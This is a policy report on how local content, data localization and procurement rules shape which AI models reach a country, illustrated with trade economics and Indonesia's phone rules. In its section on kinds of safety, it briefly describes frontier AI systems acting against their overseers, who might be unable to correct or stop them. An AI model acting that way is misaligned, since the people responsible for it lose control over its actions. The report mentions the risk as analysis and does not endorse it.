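# How local content and localization rules shape which AI models are deployed, and what that does to safety

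## What do local content and localization rules require?

A local content requirement is a rule that a product or project must contain a minimum share of domestic parts, labour, services or ownership. Governments have imposed such rules on carmakers, phone makers, oil companies and public contractors for decades. They are one kind of localization mandate, a rule that an activity such as making, hosting, storing or testing must take place in the country or be carried out by the country's own firms. Several governments now apply localization mandates to artificial intelligence, specifying whose chips a system runs on, where its data is stored, or which company trains it. These rules affect safety because they help determine which AI systems people and public bodies use, and who has the means to test them.

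There is no generally agreed definition of a local content requirement, according to CEP's *Striking a Balance on Local Content Requirements in Trade Agreements*, a think-tank study of the energy sector. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, defines these requirements fairly narrowly in *Local content requirements*, as rules that firms must use domestically made goods or domestically supplied services to operate in an economy. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as "domestic".

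### The forms the rules take

Governments can choose from several tests of what counts as local, and they usually combine them. *Made in Europe Requirements in Public Procurement* (Kapetanakis and Bechauf, 2026) lists the supplier's place of registration or business, its ownership and staffing, the value it adds in the country, the place of manufacture, the location of critical production steps, and the domestic share of components. India sets minimum shares. Under a 2017 order, its public buyers put suppliers with at least 50% local content in Class I and those with 20% to 50% in Class II, and only these two classes may bid in most tenders. A registration test is much easier to meet. Companies registered in Canada typically win 90% to 97% of public contracts there, but many outsource substantial work, buy their goods abroad or have a foreign headquarters.

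Some rules require local ownership, so registering a company locally is not enough. In *The Global Battle for Data Control*, Geist (2026) counted more than 30 countries that the US government, in its 2026 list of foreign trade barriers, faulted for restricting data or cloud services. The list includes France because of SecNumCloud, a certificate for cloud companies that handle sensitive government data. Holders must be at least 61% EU-owned and immune from non-EU law.

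A procurement preference lets foreign firms bid but puts them at a disadvantage. Under rules that took effect in January 2026, Chinese public buyers take 20% off the quoted price of a domestic product when they compare bids. A domestic bid of 120 counts as 96, so it beats a foreign bid of 100, as would any domestic bid below 125. Canada's federal buyers take off 10% for Canadian suppliers in five sectors, including information technology, so a Canadian bid below about 111 would beat a foreign bid of 100. They also reserve a quarter of the evaluation score for value added in Canada. China's discount covers listed goods but not intangible assets, Kapetanakis and Bechauf report, so a server could qualify for it where a software licence might not.

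Data localization rules require companies to store or process data inside the country. India's central bank, for instance, requires this for all payment data. The OECD's *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures* counted 100 such measures across 40 countries in early 2023, more than two-thirds of which also barred the data from leaving. Even when data stays in the country, a foreign company may still manage it on foreign software, as Singh and Sengupta (2025) point out in *Sovereign AI*.

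Compulsory testing in the country is the least common form. A conformity assessment is an official check that a product meets set requirements before anyone may sell or use it. An independent audit is testing by a body that neither built the product nor profits from its sale. South Korea's cloud certification, the Cloud Security Assurance Program, comes close to a local testing mandate. Applicants must keep their systems in Korea, employ operations staff there and use Korean encryption algorithms, and no foreign provider has obtained the middle tier or higher, according to Geist. However, the certification covers cloud security, not how an AI model behaves.

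### How many there are

The number of local content measures depends heavily on the definition used. On 13 March 2026, Global Trade Alert's *Activity Tracker*, which follows trade and industrial policy in 70 economies, listed 237 local content requirements, 3,279 incentives that reward local sourcing without requiring it, and 1,741 measures that localize public procurement. These are cumulative totals of measures introduced, and some may have lapsed. The Hinrich Foundation's *The prevalence and persistence of local content protectionism* (2025) applied a broad definition to the same database a year earlier and counted 5,504 measures, or 12.7% of all non-tariff measures on record.

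The growth in discriminatory procurement is clearer than its overall extent. Angeles (2026), in *New Converts*, counted 633 discriminatory procurement measures between 2017 and 2025, excluding contracts for particular companies. About 58% date from 2022 to 2025, with a peak of 112 in 2023. Canada, long a defender of open procurement, accounted for 28% of the 2025 measures. None of these counts has a separate figure for AI.

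### Why governments want them

Governments have traditionally adopted local content rules to create jobs and in the hope of building an industry that can later stand on its own. For AI, *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) finds four recurring arguments: the security and continuity of critical systems; economic value; models that fit local language, law and norms; and more influence over international rules.

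The security argument is that a foreign supplier might withdraw its service, or a foreign government might order it to hand over data. The usual example of the second risk is the US CLOUD Act, which asserts legal access to data that American companies hold anywhere in the world. Complaints about language and culture can be specific. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's GPT-4 described the Dokdo islets as disputed between South Korea and Japan, which contradicts Seoul's position, and how the answer spurred Korean work on national models.

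It is hard to tell a rule's motive from its text. Tanner and colleagues consider the aims often legitimate, but warn that the same policies can serve protectionism or digital repression. Geist objects to the opposite error of treating legitimate rules as suspect, since the US list groups Canada's plan for a domestic government cloud, a response to the CLOUD Act, with Turkey's blanket ban on cloud computing in public institutions.

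### What an AI service consists of

An AI service, such as a chatbot that answers patients' questions for a health ministry, has separate parts, and a country can be self-sufficient in one and depend entirely on foreign suppliers for another.

The bottom layer is chips, the specialised processors that do the arithmetic. US firms design most of the advanced ones, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. A local rule at this layer could require the ministry's supplier to run the chatbot on processors from a domestic designer. The next layer is the data centre that houses the chips. Canada has proposed that suppliers of cloud services to the government process, transmit and store all data only in Canada, and stay beyond the reach of foreign laws that allow access without Canadian consent.

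The next layer is training data, the text, images and records from which developers build a model. A rule here might require the developer to keep patient records in the country while training on them; the United Arab Emirates already restricts the movement of health data across its borders. Training produces the model's weights, often billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. A government could require that a national firm do this training. The top layer is the service, which consists of the app, the instructions and filters around the model, and the staff who run it. South Korea's demand for operations staff in Korea applies to this layer. The provider is the company that makes a model available to users in a country, and it need not be the company that trained the model.

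Few countries could localize the whole stack. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the US share of the world's AI computing power at 75% and China's at 15%. It calls what other countries do "partial sovereignty". Singapore, for example, has its own family of language models for Southeast Asia, SEA-LION, but makes no cutting-edge AI chips.

### Why "local" is hard to define for a model

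Some companies release open-weight models, meaning they publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. A developer who trains such a model further produces a derivative model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) defines a model as derived if it starts from another model's weights and adds training, compression or merging, but not if it only uses the same architecture or code.

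Much of this further training now starts from models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Its Qwen models were the base for 1% of new fine-tunes and adaptations in January 2024 and 69% by February 2026, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026). The share based on models from the American company Meta peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%.

A firm can download a Qwen model, train it for a few weeks on texts in the national language and release it under a national name. That model would pass a test of registration or ownership. It may also pass a cost-share test almost perfectly, because the foreign component was free to download and the spending went on local engineers. It would fail a test of critical processes. Canada accepts steel as domestic only if it was melted and poured in Canada, and the nearest equivalent for AI would be to require that the original training run, usually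 the most expensive step, take place at home. India refuses to count repackaged or rebranded imports as local content. Officials who applied that principle to models would have to decide how much extra training turns an import into a domestic product, and there is no obvious threshold.

### The meanings of "sovereign AI"

Governments often present these policies as "sovereign AI". The phrase broadly means AI that a state or its firms control, but people differ on what that control must cover and how complete it must be. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) distinguishes a "harder" version, in which every component is domestic, from a "softer" one, in which the state keeps some leverage over its foreign suppliers. Companies that use the term for themselves usually mean running AI on their own premises and avoiding dependence on a single vendor.

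Governments use the term "AI sovereignty" to justify opposite policies. Huynh (2026) observes in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* that the European Union's proposals restrict foreign cloud companies from sensitive work, whereas Malaysia hosts both Amazon's and Alibaba's data centres so that it can switch between them. Officials within the US government also disagree. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* contrasts the White House science office, which tells partner countries that they can become sovereign by adopting American technology, with a State Department official who calls digital sovereignty a trap.

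Companies that sell "sovereign AI" have their own reasons to keep the term loose. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) surveyed these products in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* and found that most of those from smaller firms are built on foreign technology. The chip designer Nvidia, which reportedly earns about $30 billion a year from sovereign AI sales, had led or supported "AI factories" in 25 countries by June 2026. A buyer in one of these countries gets a domestic data centre but still has an American supplier.

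Singh and Sengupta try to give the idea a formula. They score a country from 0 to 1 on data (*D*), computing (*C*), control over models (*M*) and fit with local norms (*N*), and define sovereignty as a weighted sum:

*S* = *w*<sub>D</sub>*D* + *w*<sub>C</sub>*C* + *w*<sub>M</sub>*M* + *w*<sub>N</sub>*N*, where the weights add up to 1.

The weights are political choices, so two governments with identical assets can score differently. The formula for *M* includes money spent directly on models and the product of data and computing power, *D* × *C*. A country with plentiful data but almost no computing power therefore gets very little from its data when it tries to build its own models. The index is a planning aid and does not measure how safe the resulting models are.

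### What it means to deploy a model

A model can reach a country's users when a provider offers it to the public, the state buys it, or a regulator permits it in a supervised sector such as banking or medicine. Local rules often close one of these routes and leave the others open. Angeles notes that several governments banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from official devices in 2025, but such bans do not cover private phones. Pakistan's financial regulators bar banks from running core systems on cloud services abroad, which would keep a foreign-hosted model out of those systems but would not stop a student from using it for homework. China's restriction is broader, since foreign companies may provide cloud computing there only through Chinese partners.

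### The kinds of safety at stake

"Safety" covers several different harms. A model may give unreliable or harmful answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of researchers, includes invented facts, flawed code and misleading medical advice among these failures, and finds that no combination of current methods removes them entirely. A service may have security flaws that let an attacker steal data or take over the system. Criminals may misuse a model that works as its makers intended, for fraud or to write malicious software. Very capable systems might act against the wishes of the people in charge of them, and those people could be unable to correct or stop them. Researchers call this loss of control, and it chiefly concerns frontier models, those at or near the highest capability at the time.

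One rule can reduce one of these harms and increase another. For example, a government might bar public hospitals from using a frontier model hosted abroad, and the hospitals might switch to a domestic derivative of an open-weight model. Patient records would then be out of reach of foreign courts, and answers in the national language might improve, but the replacement might also make more medical mistakes. If its weights are public, criminals can retrain it to ignore its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. The risk of losing control of the AI may fall because the weaker model can do less.

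The substitution effect is the change in harm when users move from an excluded model to its replacement. Harm can rise or fall depending on what people actually switch to, which may be a product the rule's drafters never considered. The capacity effect is the change in harm when a localization mandate creates people and institutions able to test models independently. Substitution begins the day users such as hospitals change supplier, but testing capacity needs laboratories, trained staff and access to the models, which take years to establish even where the rule funds them.

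## How does a local content rule change which products reach a market?

A local content rule changes what people can buy or use by changing what suppliers find worth selling. A foreign supplier can comply, pay whatever penalty the rule sets, offer a reduced product, delay its entry, or leave.

AI providers already do some of these things. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced in October 2026 that it would process data from India on servers inside the country, through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, according to the Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026). Delays are also common, and Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reports them for language models in Europe, although such privacy rules need not require anything to be local. A provider could also offer a weaker product by hosting a small model in the country and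 keeping its best one abroad. The price preference in Chinese public procurement in effect penalizes foreign bidders.

A supplier picks the cheapest way to respond to a local content rule. Economists have studied this choice most closely for cars, where the rules are long-standing and the data are good.

### What a content rule does to costs

The standard analysis comes from Grossman (1981), in *The Theory of Domestic Content Protection and Content Preference*. A manufacturer makes a final product from labour and a material input. It can buy the input at home or abroad, the two versions work equally well, and the foreign one is cheaper. The government then requires that a fraction *k* of the inputs be domestic. If the rule counts physical units, each additional input costs the manufacturer a weighted average of the two prices, as Lambson (1988), in *Trade Restraints, Intermediate Goods, and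 World Market Conditions*, explains:

cost per input = *k* × domestic price + (1 − *k*) × foreign price

Suppose an hour of computing costs an AI provider $2 on imported chips and $3 on equally fast domestic ones. If a rule requires half the hours to run on domestic chips, the average hour costs $2.50, or 25% more. Domestic chip makers gain customers, but the higher cost leads the provider to raise its price or offer less, so it needs fewer hours. If its use falls from 100 million hours to 90 million, domestic chips supply 45 million of them, and the service shrinks by a tenth.

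Grossman showed that a local content rule can raise or lower the combined value added of input makers and final producers. A fall is more likely if input makers barely expand when their price rises and final producers cut output sharply when inputs become more expensive. Advanced chips probably meet the first condition in most countries, since few could build the factories quickly at any price. The rule would then mostly make existing domestic chips more expensive. Grossman and Ing, in their introduction to the 2024 collection *Local Content Requirements*, suggest that this loss of output may explain why studies so often find disappointing effects on jobs and investment.

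Mussa (1984), in *The Economics of Content Protection*, dropped the assumption that domestic and imported inputs are interchangeable. In his model, firms localize the easiest steps first, and each further step costs more. A requirement slightly above the level of domestic content firms would choose anyway helps domestic suppliers, but a stricter one keeps helping them only if customers are not too sensitive to price. Price sensitivity matters less if the rule binds only foreign firms, because some of those firms' customers switch to domestic firms that buy domestic inputs.

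Mussa also gave a reason to doubt that content rules help a young industry mature. A firm that learns to manage with fewer domestic inputs falls below its required share and must replace some imported inputs with domestic ones, which reduces the saving. An AI provider under a domestic-chip rule would therefore gain less from making its software run efficiently on those chips, although better software is one of the things a new chip maker most needs.

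A rule can also be impossible to meet. Gupta (2022), in *A Simple Model of Local Content Requirements*, describes a firm that sells 30 units at a price of 9. An imported input costs 1, a domestic one costs 3, and the imported one does the work of one and a half domestic ones. With no rule, the firm buys only imports and earns a profit of 250. Profit falls to 208 if domestic inputs must make up 20% of the product's value, and to 187 at 30%. At 40% the firm stops producing, because even a unit made entirely from domestic inputs contains only 3 worth of them and sells for 9, so its domestic share cannot exceed a third. The model assumes that prices are fixed and suppliers don't improve, so it describes only the short run.

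### Why a stricter rule can reduce local content

Gupta's firm cannot pay a charge instead of meeting the rule, but many real rules allow this, including the rules of origin in trade agreements. Under these, a product crosses borders within a region free of tariffs only if enough of its value comes from the region. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) set the minimum for cars at 62.5%. The USMCA, which replaced NAFTA in 2020, raised it in steps to 75%. A carmaker that falls short pays the ordinary US tariff, which was 2.5% on cars and 25% on light trucks when economists studied the change.

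Head, Mayer and Melitz (2022), in *The Laffer Curve for Rules of Origin*, modelled the carmaker's decision. A car has a very large number of parts, and the cost of each varies at random between the region and abroad. Without a rule, the firm buys each part wherever it is cheaper. To meet a rule, it switches parts to regional suppliers, starting with those where the difference in cost is smallest. If a rule forces the firm to buy a share *r* of its parts in the region, its total cost is

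*C*(*r*) = *r*<sup>1 + 1/*θ*</sup> + *δ*(1 − *r*)<sup>1 + 1/*θ*</sup>

Here *δ* is the average cost of foreign parts relative to regional ones, and *θ* is higher when costs vary less from part to part. If foreign and regional parts cost a firm the same on average (*δ* = 1) and *θ* = 4, the firm buys half its parts in the region without a content rule, at a cost of 0.841. A 75% rule raises that cost by 4%, to 0.875, and a 90% rule raises it by 11%, to 0.933.

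Suppose the tariff would cost this firm 10%. Meeting a 75% regional content requirement is cheaper than paying the tariff, so the firm raises its regional share from 50% to 75%. Meeting a 90% requirement costs more than the tariff, so the firm pays the tariff instead. It then has no reason to buy any regional part that costs more than the foreign one, and its regional share returns to 50%, where it was before the rule.

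Firms stop complying at different points, so the average regional share of content rises and then falls as the requirement gets stricter. Head and colleagues named this pattern after the Laffer curve, which has the same shape for tax revenue as the tax rate goes up. The fall can be larger if firms can move their assembly plants. Plants outside the region buy fewer regional parts because of shipping costs, so regional content can end up lower than with no rule at all.

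Stricter content rules can lead firms to stop complying, which can shrink or reverse the gain in local jobs. Head, Mayer and Melitz (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of High Regional Content Requirements*, fitted the model to data on cars sold in North America. Raising the required share of regional content from 62.5% to 75% would have increased employment in parts factories by 20% if every car model had complied. They estimated a gain of only 2.3%, mainly because about a quarter of car models would stop complying. The 85% requirement that US negotiators originally asked for would have cut parts employment by 0.6% compared with the 75% rule. A 100% requirement would have cut it by 4.7%, with only 4.4% of car models complying.

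Where the peak lies is less certain. The 2022 version of the analysis estimated that the 75% rule raises employment by 1.2%. In the journal version, Head, Mayer and Melitz (2024) found that the rule lowers employment for cars in all three countries even if no plant moves. Once plants can move, North American employment falls by half a percent for both cars and trucks. All three versions find that a strict enough rule backfires, but they differ on whether 75% is already too strict.

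Trade records fit the theory. In 2019, 99.4% of cars shipped from Mexico to the United States used the tariff-free route. By 2021, when the required share of regional content had reached 69%, only 86.8% did. Mexican trucks, which would otherwise face a 25% tariff, still used the route for 99.8% of shipments. Trucks went through the same pandemic and a similar tightening of the rules, so the smaller penalty on cars is the most likely explanation. The US Government Accountability Office, whose figures appear in the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *CUSMA and the North American electric vehicle transition*, found that importers paid duty on $1.1 billion of automotive goods from Canada and Mexico in the three years before the new agreement and on $16.5 billion in the three years after.

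In Indonesia, few firms comply with a local content rule, and it achieves almost nothing. Since 2013 the country has set minimum local shares for suppliers to its oil and gas producers, with a fee of 15% for those who fall short. Ing and Zhang (2023), in *Quantifying the Impacts of Local Content Requirements*, simulated the effect on Indonesian manufacturers. Only about 7% of firms had less local content than the rule required, and about 7% of those chose to comply. The compliers raised their average local content from 37% to 40%. However, the rule also made domestic inputs slightly more expensive for other firms, which bought a little less of them, and local content across the economy fell from 83.96% to 83.95%.

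These results depend on firms being able to pay instead of complying. Many AI rules are stricter, and a provider without the required certificate or local data centre cannot sell to the customers they cover. A provider that leaves that part of the market rather than comply may also drop the local investment it had already made. Head and colleagues describe a Canadian car plant that buys its engines in North America and its transmissions in Japan. If a new rule makes the plant give up on complying, it no longer has a reason to buy the engines locally either. Similarly, an AI provider might run a data centre and a support team in a country to satisfy a modest rule, then close both when a stricter rule also requires domestic chips.

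### Why small markets lose suppliers first

Some costs of complying grow with sales, such as the extra cost of each hour of computing on domestic chips. Others are about the same in a country of 3 million people as in one of 300 million. They include certification, a local legal entity, setting up a separate copy of the service, and protecting the model's weights there.

If a provider earns $30 million a year in a country and localization costs $20 million a year, it still makes $10 million and stays. If localization costs $40 million, it would lose $10 million a year, so it leaves. In a country a tenth of the size, it would earn $3 million, and either cost would drive it out. A large country can therefore keep its suppliers under a rule that would drive them out of a small one.

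Exporters behave as though such fixed costs matter. *An Anatomy of International Trade* (Eaton, Kortum and Kramarz, 2011) examined the sales of French manufacturers in 113 destinations, including France. More French firms sold in larger markets, even after allowing for the French share of each market. The same economists' earlier paper, *Dissecting Trade* (2004), found that about 60% of the variation in market size was reflected in the number of French firms selling in each market, and the rest in how much each firm sold.

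New medicines are a closer comparison with AI models, because they are expensive to develop and cheap to copy, and each country has its own approval process. Danzon, Wang and Wang, in *The Impact of Price Regulation on the Launch Delay of New Drugs*, followed 85 new drugs across 25 markets in the 1990s. Companies launched 73 of them in the United States, 28 in New Zealand and 26 in Portugal. Countries with smaller expected sales or lower expected prices waited longer, after allowing for income. Market size was not the only factor, since Japan, a large market, got only 13 of the drugs.

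Danzon and colleagues also found that, within the European Union, the countries hurt most were those from which traders were likely to re-export drugs. A low price there could undercut sales elsewhere, so companies held drugs back from those markets. AI providers could similarly worry about setting a precedent. If a small country demands that a company store its model weights on a state-approved server, the company may refuse even if that market alone would be profitable, because larger countries might then demand the same.

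Fixed costs also favour open-weight models, because local firms can run them without the developer entering the country. The developer of a closed model has to set up or approve a local installation and protect it. A hosting rule is therefore likely to push small countries towards open-weight models and their derivatives, whether or not anyone intended that.

Macatangay (2016), in *Optimal local content requirement policies for extractive industries*, makes an economic argument for content rules. He argues that a foreign investor can bring benefits it is not paid for, such as workers' new skills, and that a well-designed rule acts as a subsidy for them. He proposes that the government cut a mining or oil company's royalties to compensate for the extra cost of buying locally, and set a penalty higher than any remaining cost. If local suppliers fail to improve after several rounds, the government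 should end the support. For AI, the unpaid benefit might be a group of people in the country who know how to test models. But an oil company cannot move its field and has few alternatives once it has invested, while an AI provider can switch off its service in a small country and lose little. The government therefore has less room to impose costs on an AI provider.

### A worked example of the two safety effects

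When suppliers leave, safety depends on what their customers use next (the substitution effect) and on whether the country gets better at finding faults (the capacity effect). An example with invented figures shows how the two effects combine.

Suppose people in a country use a foreign model 100 million times a month, and it fails seriously, for instance by giving dangerous medical advice, twice per million uses, or 200 times a month. A localization mandate then moves 40% of this use to a local model that fails six times per million. The foreign model now fails 60 × 2 = 120 times a month and the local one 40 × 6 = 240 times, for a total of 360. The substitution effect is 160 extra failures a month.

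Now suppose the mandate also funds an independent auditor, which finds faults and gets them fixed. To bring the total back to 200, an auditor covering every model must prevent 160 of the 360 failures, or about 44%. An auditor with access only to local models must prevent 160 of their 240 failures, or two thirds. If only 10% of use had moved, the total would be 240, and the auditor covering every model would need to prevent only 17%. The auditor limited to local models would need to prevent two thirds however many users moved, because it must cut the local model's failure rate from six per million to the foreign model's two.

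If the government could have set up the auditor without the mandate, then only bringing failures back to 200 does not make the mandate worthwhile. Without the mandate, an auditor that prevented 44% of the original 200 failures would have left about 111. The mandate deserves credit for the capacity effect only if it made the auditor possible, for example by raising the money or by getting access to models that foreign providers would otherwise have withheld.

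If the local model is safer, the mandate reduces failures instead. If the foreign model fails six times per million and the local one twice, the country starts with 600 failures a month. The mandate cuts them to 440 before any auditing, with 360 from the foreign model and 80 from the local one. The table shows the monthly failures in both cases, with an auditor that prevents either 44% of all failures or two thirds of those from the local model.

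| | Foreign model safer | Local model safer |
|---|---|---|
| No mandate, no auditor | 200 | 600 |
| Mandate, no auditor | 360 | 440 |
| Mandate, auditor covers all models | 200 | 244 |
| Mandate, auditor covers local models only | 200 | 387 |
| No mandate, auditor covers all models | 111 | 333 |

In the second case, the local-only auditor achieves much less than the one that covers everything, because most of the remaining failures come from the foreign model, which it cannot examine.

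If the foreign model is safer and the auditor takes three years to become effective, the country will have had 5,760 extra failures by then. An auditor that only returns the monthly total to 200 never makes up for them. The example also assumes that everyone who loses the foreign model switches to the local one. If 10 million of the 40 million displaced uses stop instead, monthly failures are 300 rather than 360, but the people who stop lose whatever help the model gave them, and some may turn to a worse source of advice.

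The real values of most of these quantities are unknown. Researchers have measured differences between models on prepared test questions, but such tests do not measure how many serious failures occur per million ordinary uses. It is hard to predict how many users a rule will move and to which product, or what fraction of failures a new auditor would prevent. The example also counts every serious failure equally, so a rare disaster would need separate treatment.

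## What did local content rules do to phones and network equipment?

Phones and network equipment offer evidence on which products a rule removes and what people use instead. The worked example used invented answers to both questions. Indonesia is the most useful case because its rule determines whether a company may sell a phone to the public, whereas most governments only favour local products in their own purchases.

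### How Indonesia counts a phone's local share

In Indonesia, a 4G or 5G device must meet the local content rule to get the technical certificate it needs for sale on the private market, according to *Economic Impacts of Local Content Requirements in Indonesia* (Aswicahyono, Fauri and colleagues, 2023), a study for the Jakarta think tank CSIS Indonesia. A phone that works perfectly can still be refused the certificate because too little of it counts as Indonesian.

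Officials first planned to require at least 40% local content in phones. Phone importers asked for less, and the communications minister warned that no brand, iPhones included, could enter the market without meeting the quota, according to The Jakarta Post's *New smartphone regulation may boost smuggling* (2015). The government set the minimum for phones at 20% in 2015 and raised it to 30% in 2017. An October 2021 regulation raised it to 35%. The minimum for base stations, which connect phones to the network, rose from 30% to 40% in 2017.

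Limenta and Ing (2022), in *Indonesia's Local Content Requirements*, set out how officials calculate the share. Manufacturing (materials, labour and machinery) counts for 70%, development (licences, firmware and industrial design) for 20%, and applications for 10%:

local share = 0.7 × manufacturing + 0.2 × development + 0.1 × applications

A phone that is 30% local in manufacturing, 20% in development and 100% in applications scores 21 + 4 + 10 = 35% and just passes, although 70% of its manufacturing value is foreign. Expensive phones can instead use a software route, which gives most of the weight to locally developed applications.

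A company can also earn its local content percentage without a local factory by investing in innovation in Indonesia, for example in research or training centres. Larger investments earn a higher percentage. For such a phone, the percentage measures what its maker has spent in the country, and the phone itself may contain nothing Indonesian.

### Factories, imports and prices

The rule brought assembly to Indonesia. Between 2015 and 2020, imports of finished devices fell by two thirds in value, with nearly all of that fall in the first year, while imports of components tripled. Based on Aswicahyono and colleagues' figures, the combined import bill was about 50% higher in 2020 than in 2015. Some of the increase must come from a growing market, so the rule may not have caused it. But the new factories mostly put together foreign parts, work that Aswicahyono and colleagues describe as simple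 and labour-intensive.

Aswicahyono and colleagues also looked for effects on manufacturers in general. They used nearly 59,000 survey observations of large and medium-sized firms from 2018 and 2019, and compared each firm's performance with the average local content rate the industry ministry had certified in that firm's sector. They controlled for imported inputs, foreign ownership and exporting. If the paper measures the rate in percentage points, firms in a sector with a rate ten points higher had about 3% lower output and 4% lower productivity. Among makers of electronics, medical equipment and medicines, productivity was 6% lower and exports about 17% lower.

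These are correlations, and the second set is fragile. The local content rate is a sector average, and the smaller group covers only four broad sectors over two years, so the rate has at most eight values. Any other difference between drug makers and electronics makers could produce the same pattern.

Vadila and Christian (2024), in *The Effects of Local Content Requirements on Trade*, used a stronger design. They went through Indonesian regulations from 2004 to 2020, found 16 sets that imposed local content rules, and matched them to trade records for 9,342 product categories. Rules came to cover 740 of these categories, at different dates. An event study then compares how trade in each newly covered product changed with how trade in products outside the rules changed over the same years. In simplified form, the equation for product *i* in year *t* is

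ln(1 + trade<sub>it</sub>) = Σ<sub>e</sub> *β*<sub>e</sub> × [*t* is *e* years after the first rule] + controls + *α*<sub>i</sub> + *γ*<sub>t</sub> + error

The term *α*<sub>i</sub> controls for permanent differences between products, and *γ*<sub>t</sub> controls for shocks that hit all products in a year. *β*<sub>e</sub> is the estimated effect of the rule *e* years after it began. The method assumes that, without the rule, covered and uncovered products would have changed in the same way over time. Vadila and Christian used a version that remains valid when the effect differs between industries, as it probably does here.

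In Indonesia, imports of covered products averaged about 21% higher after a rule than they would otherwise have been, and exports about 6% lower, but chance could easily explain both differences. Vadila and Christian found that imports of high-tech products roughly doubled, but this result deserves little weight because those products were already on a different trend before the rules began. The study treats a 20% requirement and a 70% requirement alike, leaves out rules that apply only to government purchasing, and does not report phones separately. It provides no evidence that local content rules reduced Indonesia's reliance on imports.

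Neither study measured what customers paid for phones, so the effect on prices is unknown, though economic theory points to higher prices. Local manufacturers want to keep the rule. When the government planned to relax it in 2025, the device makers' association warned of a flood of imports and lost jobs (*Tech industry pushes back against plan to relax local content rules*, The Jakarta Post, 2025).

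Smuggling is also hard to attribute to the content rules. The Trade Ministry estimated that about 50 million phones in circulation in 2013 were illegal, according to Indonesia Investments, so the problem was large before the 4G rule existed. Analysts expected the rule to make it worse. But *The War on Illegal Phones*, an economist's blog post, discusses how smugglers avoid taxes as well as content rules, and a count of illegal phones cannot separate the two motives. Since 2020, Indonesian networks have also blocked handsets whose identity numbers are missing from a national register. Measuring the substitution effect would require testing a sample of smuggled phones for altered software, missing updates or faulty batteries, and nobody appears to have done this.

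### The iPhone 16

Apple had no phone factory in Indonesia and had met the rule through the investment route, by running academies that train app developers. The industry ministry said Apple had invested 1.48 trillion of the 1.71 trillion rupiah it had promised, leaving it about $15 million short. Its local content certification had also expired.

The iPhone 16 went on sale in other countries in September 2024. In October the ministry announced that Apple could not sell it in Indonesia until the company met its commitment and renewed its certification. Indonesian shops also could not sell Google's Pixel phones, which had no certificate either.

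Apple offered about $10 million in November, then raised the offer to about $100 million. Officials called this unfair, pointing to Apple's sales in Indonesia and its much larger investments in Vietnam. In January 2025 the investment minister spoke of a $1 billion plant on the island of Batam to make AirTags, Apple's tracking devices. The industry minister, Agus Gumiwang Kartasasmita, still refused the certificate because, he said, an AirTag is not part of a phone and could not count towards a phone's local share.

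The two sides settled on 26 February 2025. According to the government, Apple paid about $10 million for its earlier shortfall and committed more than $300 million to projects including supplier plants for accessories and components and a research and training programme. The settlement did not include an iPhone assembly plant. The ministry issued the certificates in March, and sales began on 11 April.

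Indonesia therefore turned a shortfall of about $15 million into promises worth about twenty times as much, but this delayed the iPhone 16 by nearly seven months. Its market of about 280 million people gave it that bargaining power. The iPhone 16 that Indonesians could buy in April was the same product the ministry had refused in October.

During the ban, buyers could keep an old phone, choose another brand, buy an earlier iPhone or bring the new one from abroad. The ministry estimated in late October that about 9,000 iPhone 16s had already entered in luggage or by post, which was legal for personal use but not for resale. Nobody seems to have published figures on the other choices or their consequences for security. The harm was probably small for people who bought an earlier iPhone, since Apple was still sending it security updates, and larger for anyone who kept a phone that no longer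 received them.

As a safety measure, an investment route for AI would have the same weakness. A provider could fund a training centre, get approved and release the same model it would have released anyway. Only investment in testing would affect safety, and Indonesia's formula gave no particular credit for that.

### The exemption for American companies

A year after the settlement, Indonesia agreed to exempt American firms from the rule in a trade agreement signed with the United States in Washington on 19 February 2026. Indonesia gave up several long-standing policies in exchange for a US tariff of 19%, a deal analysts considered lopsided, according to The Jakarta Post's *RI upends domestic policies to get 19 tariffs in US trade deal* (2026).

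The *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) requires Indonesia to "exempt U.S. companies and U.S. goods from local content requirements". That the exemption covers companies as well as goods matters for Apple, whose suppliers assemble most iPhones in Asia. South Korean and Chinese phone makers do not get this exemption. The clause appears under the heading "Industrial Goods", so it is doubtful that it would cover an American AI service. A separate article bars Indonesia from introducing new barriers that treat American service suppliers worse than domestic ones, which could restrict a future rule favouring Indonesian models.

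Under the agreement, Indonesia must also let accredited American bodies test and certify information technology goods, and must generally admit American goods that meet US or international standards without further conformity assessment. Indonesian laboratories would therefore lose some routine work on American products. Indonesia may not demand source code as a condition of doing business, except in government procurement, but a regulator can still require it for a specific investigation.

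The exemption does not appear to be in force. The agreement takes effect 90 days after both governments confirm in writing that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they choose another date. In July 2026 Jakarta was seeking better terms after Washington imposed a 10% duty over forced labour (Juwita 2026, *Indonesia seeks better US tariff terms after 10% forced-labor duty*). In August the Indonesian government still hoped to conclude the process within the year (Ariesta 2026, *Tarif Resiprokal RI-AS Ditargetkan Selesai Tahun Ini, Kerja Paksa Kena 10 Persen*). In October the trade minister was urging implementation (Devina 2026, *Mendag Dorong ART RI-AS, Perkuat Kepastian dan Akses Pasar*). By late November Indonesian officials were preparing a response to a proposed new US tariff of 18% (Hamdani 2026, *RI Siapkan Langkah Hadapi Usulan Tarif Baru AS 18 Persen*).

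### Brazil's tax breaks and spectrum conditions

Brazil offered tax breaks, whereas Indonesia used a ban. Under a 1991 law, makers of computers, phones and telecoms equipment paid much less industrial tax if they carried out listed production steps in Brazil and spent part of their revenue on research there. When the telecoms regulator, Anatel, auctioned 4G frequencies in 2012, it also required winning operators to direct at least 60% of their spending on network goods and services to Brazilian products, rising to 70% from 2017. Part of that had to go to technology developed in Brazil.

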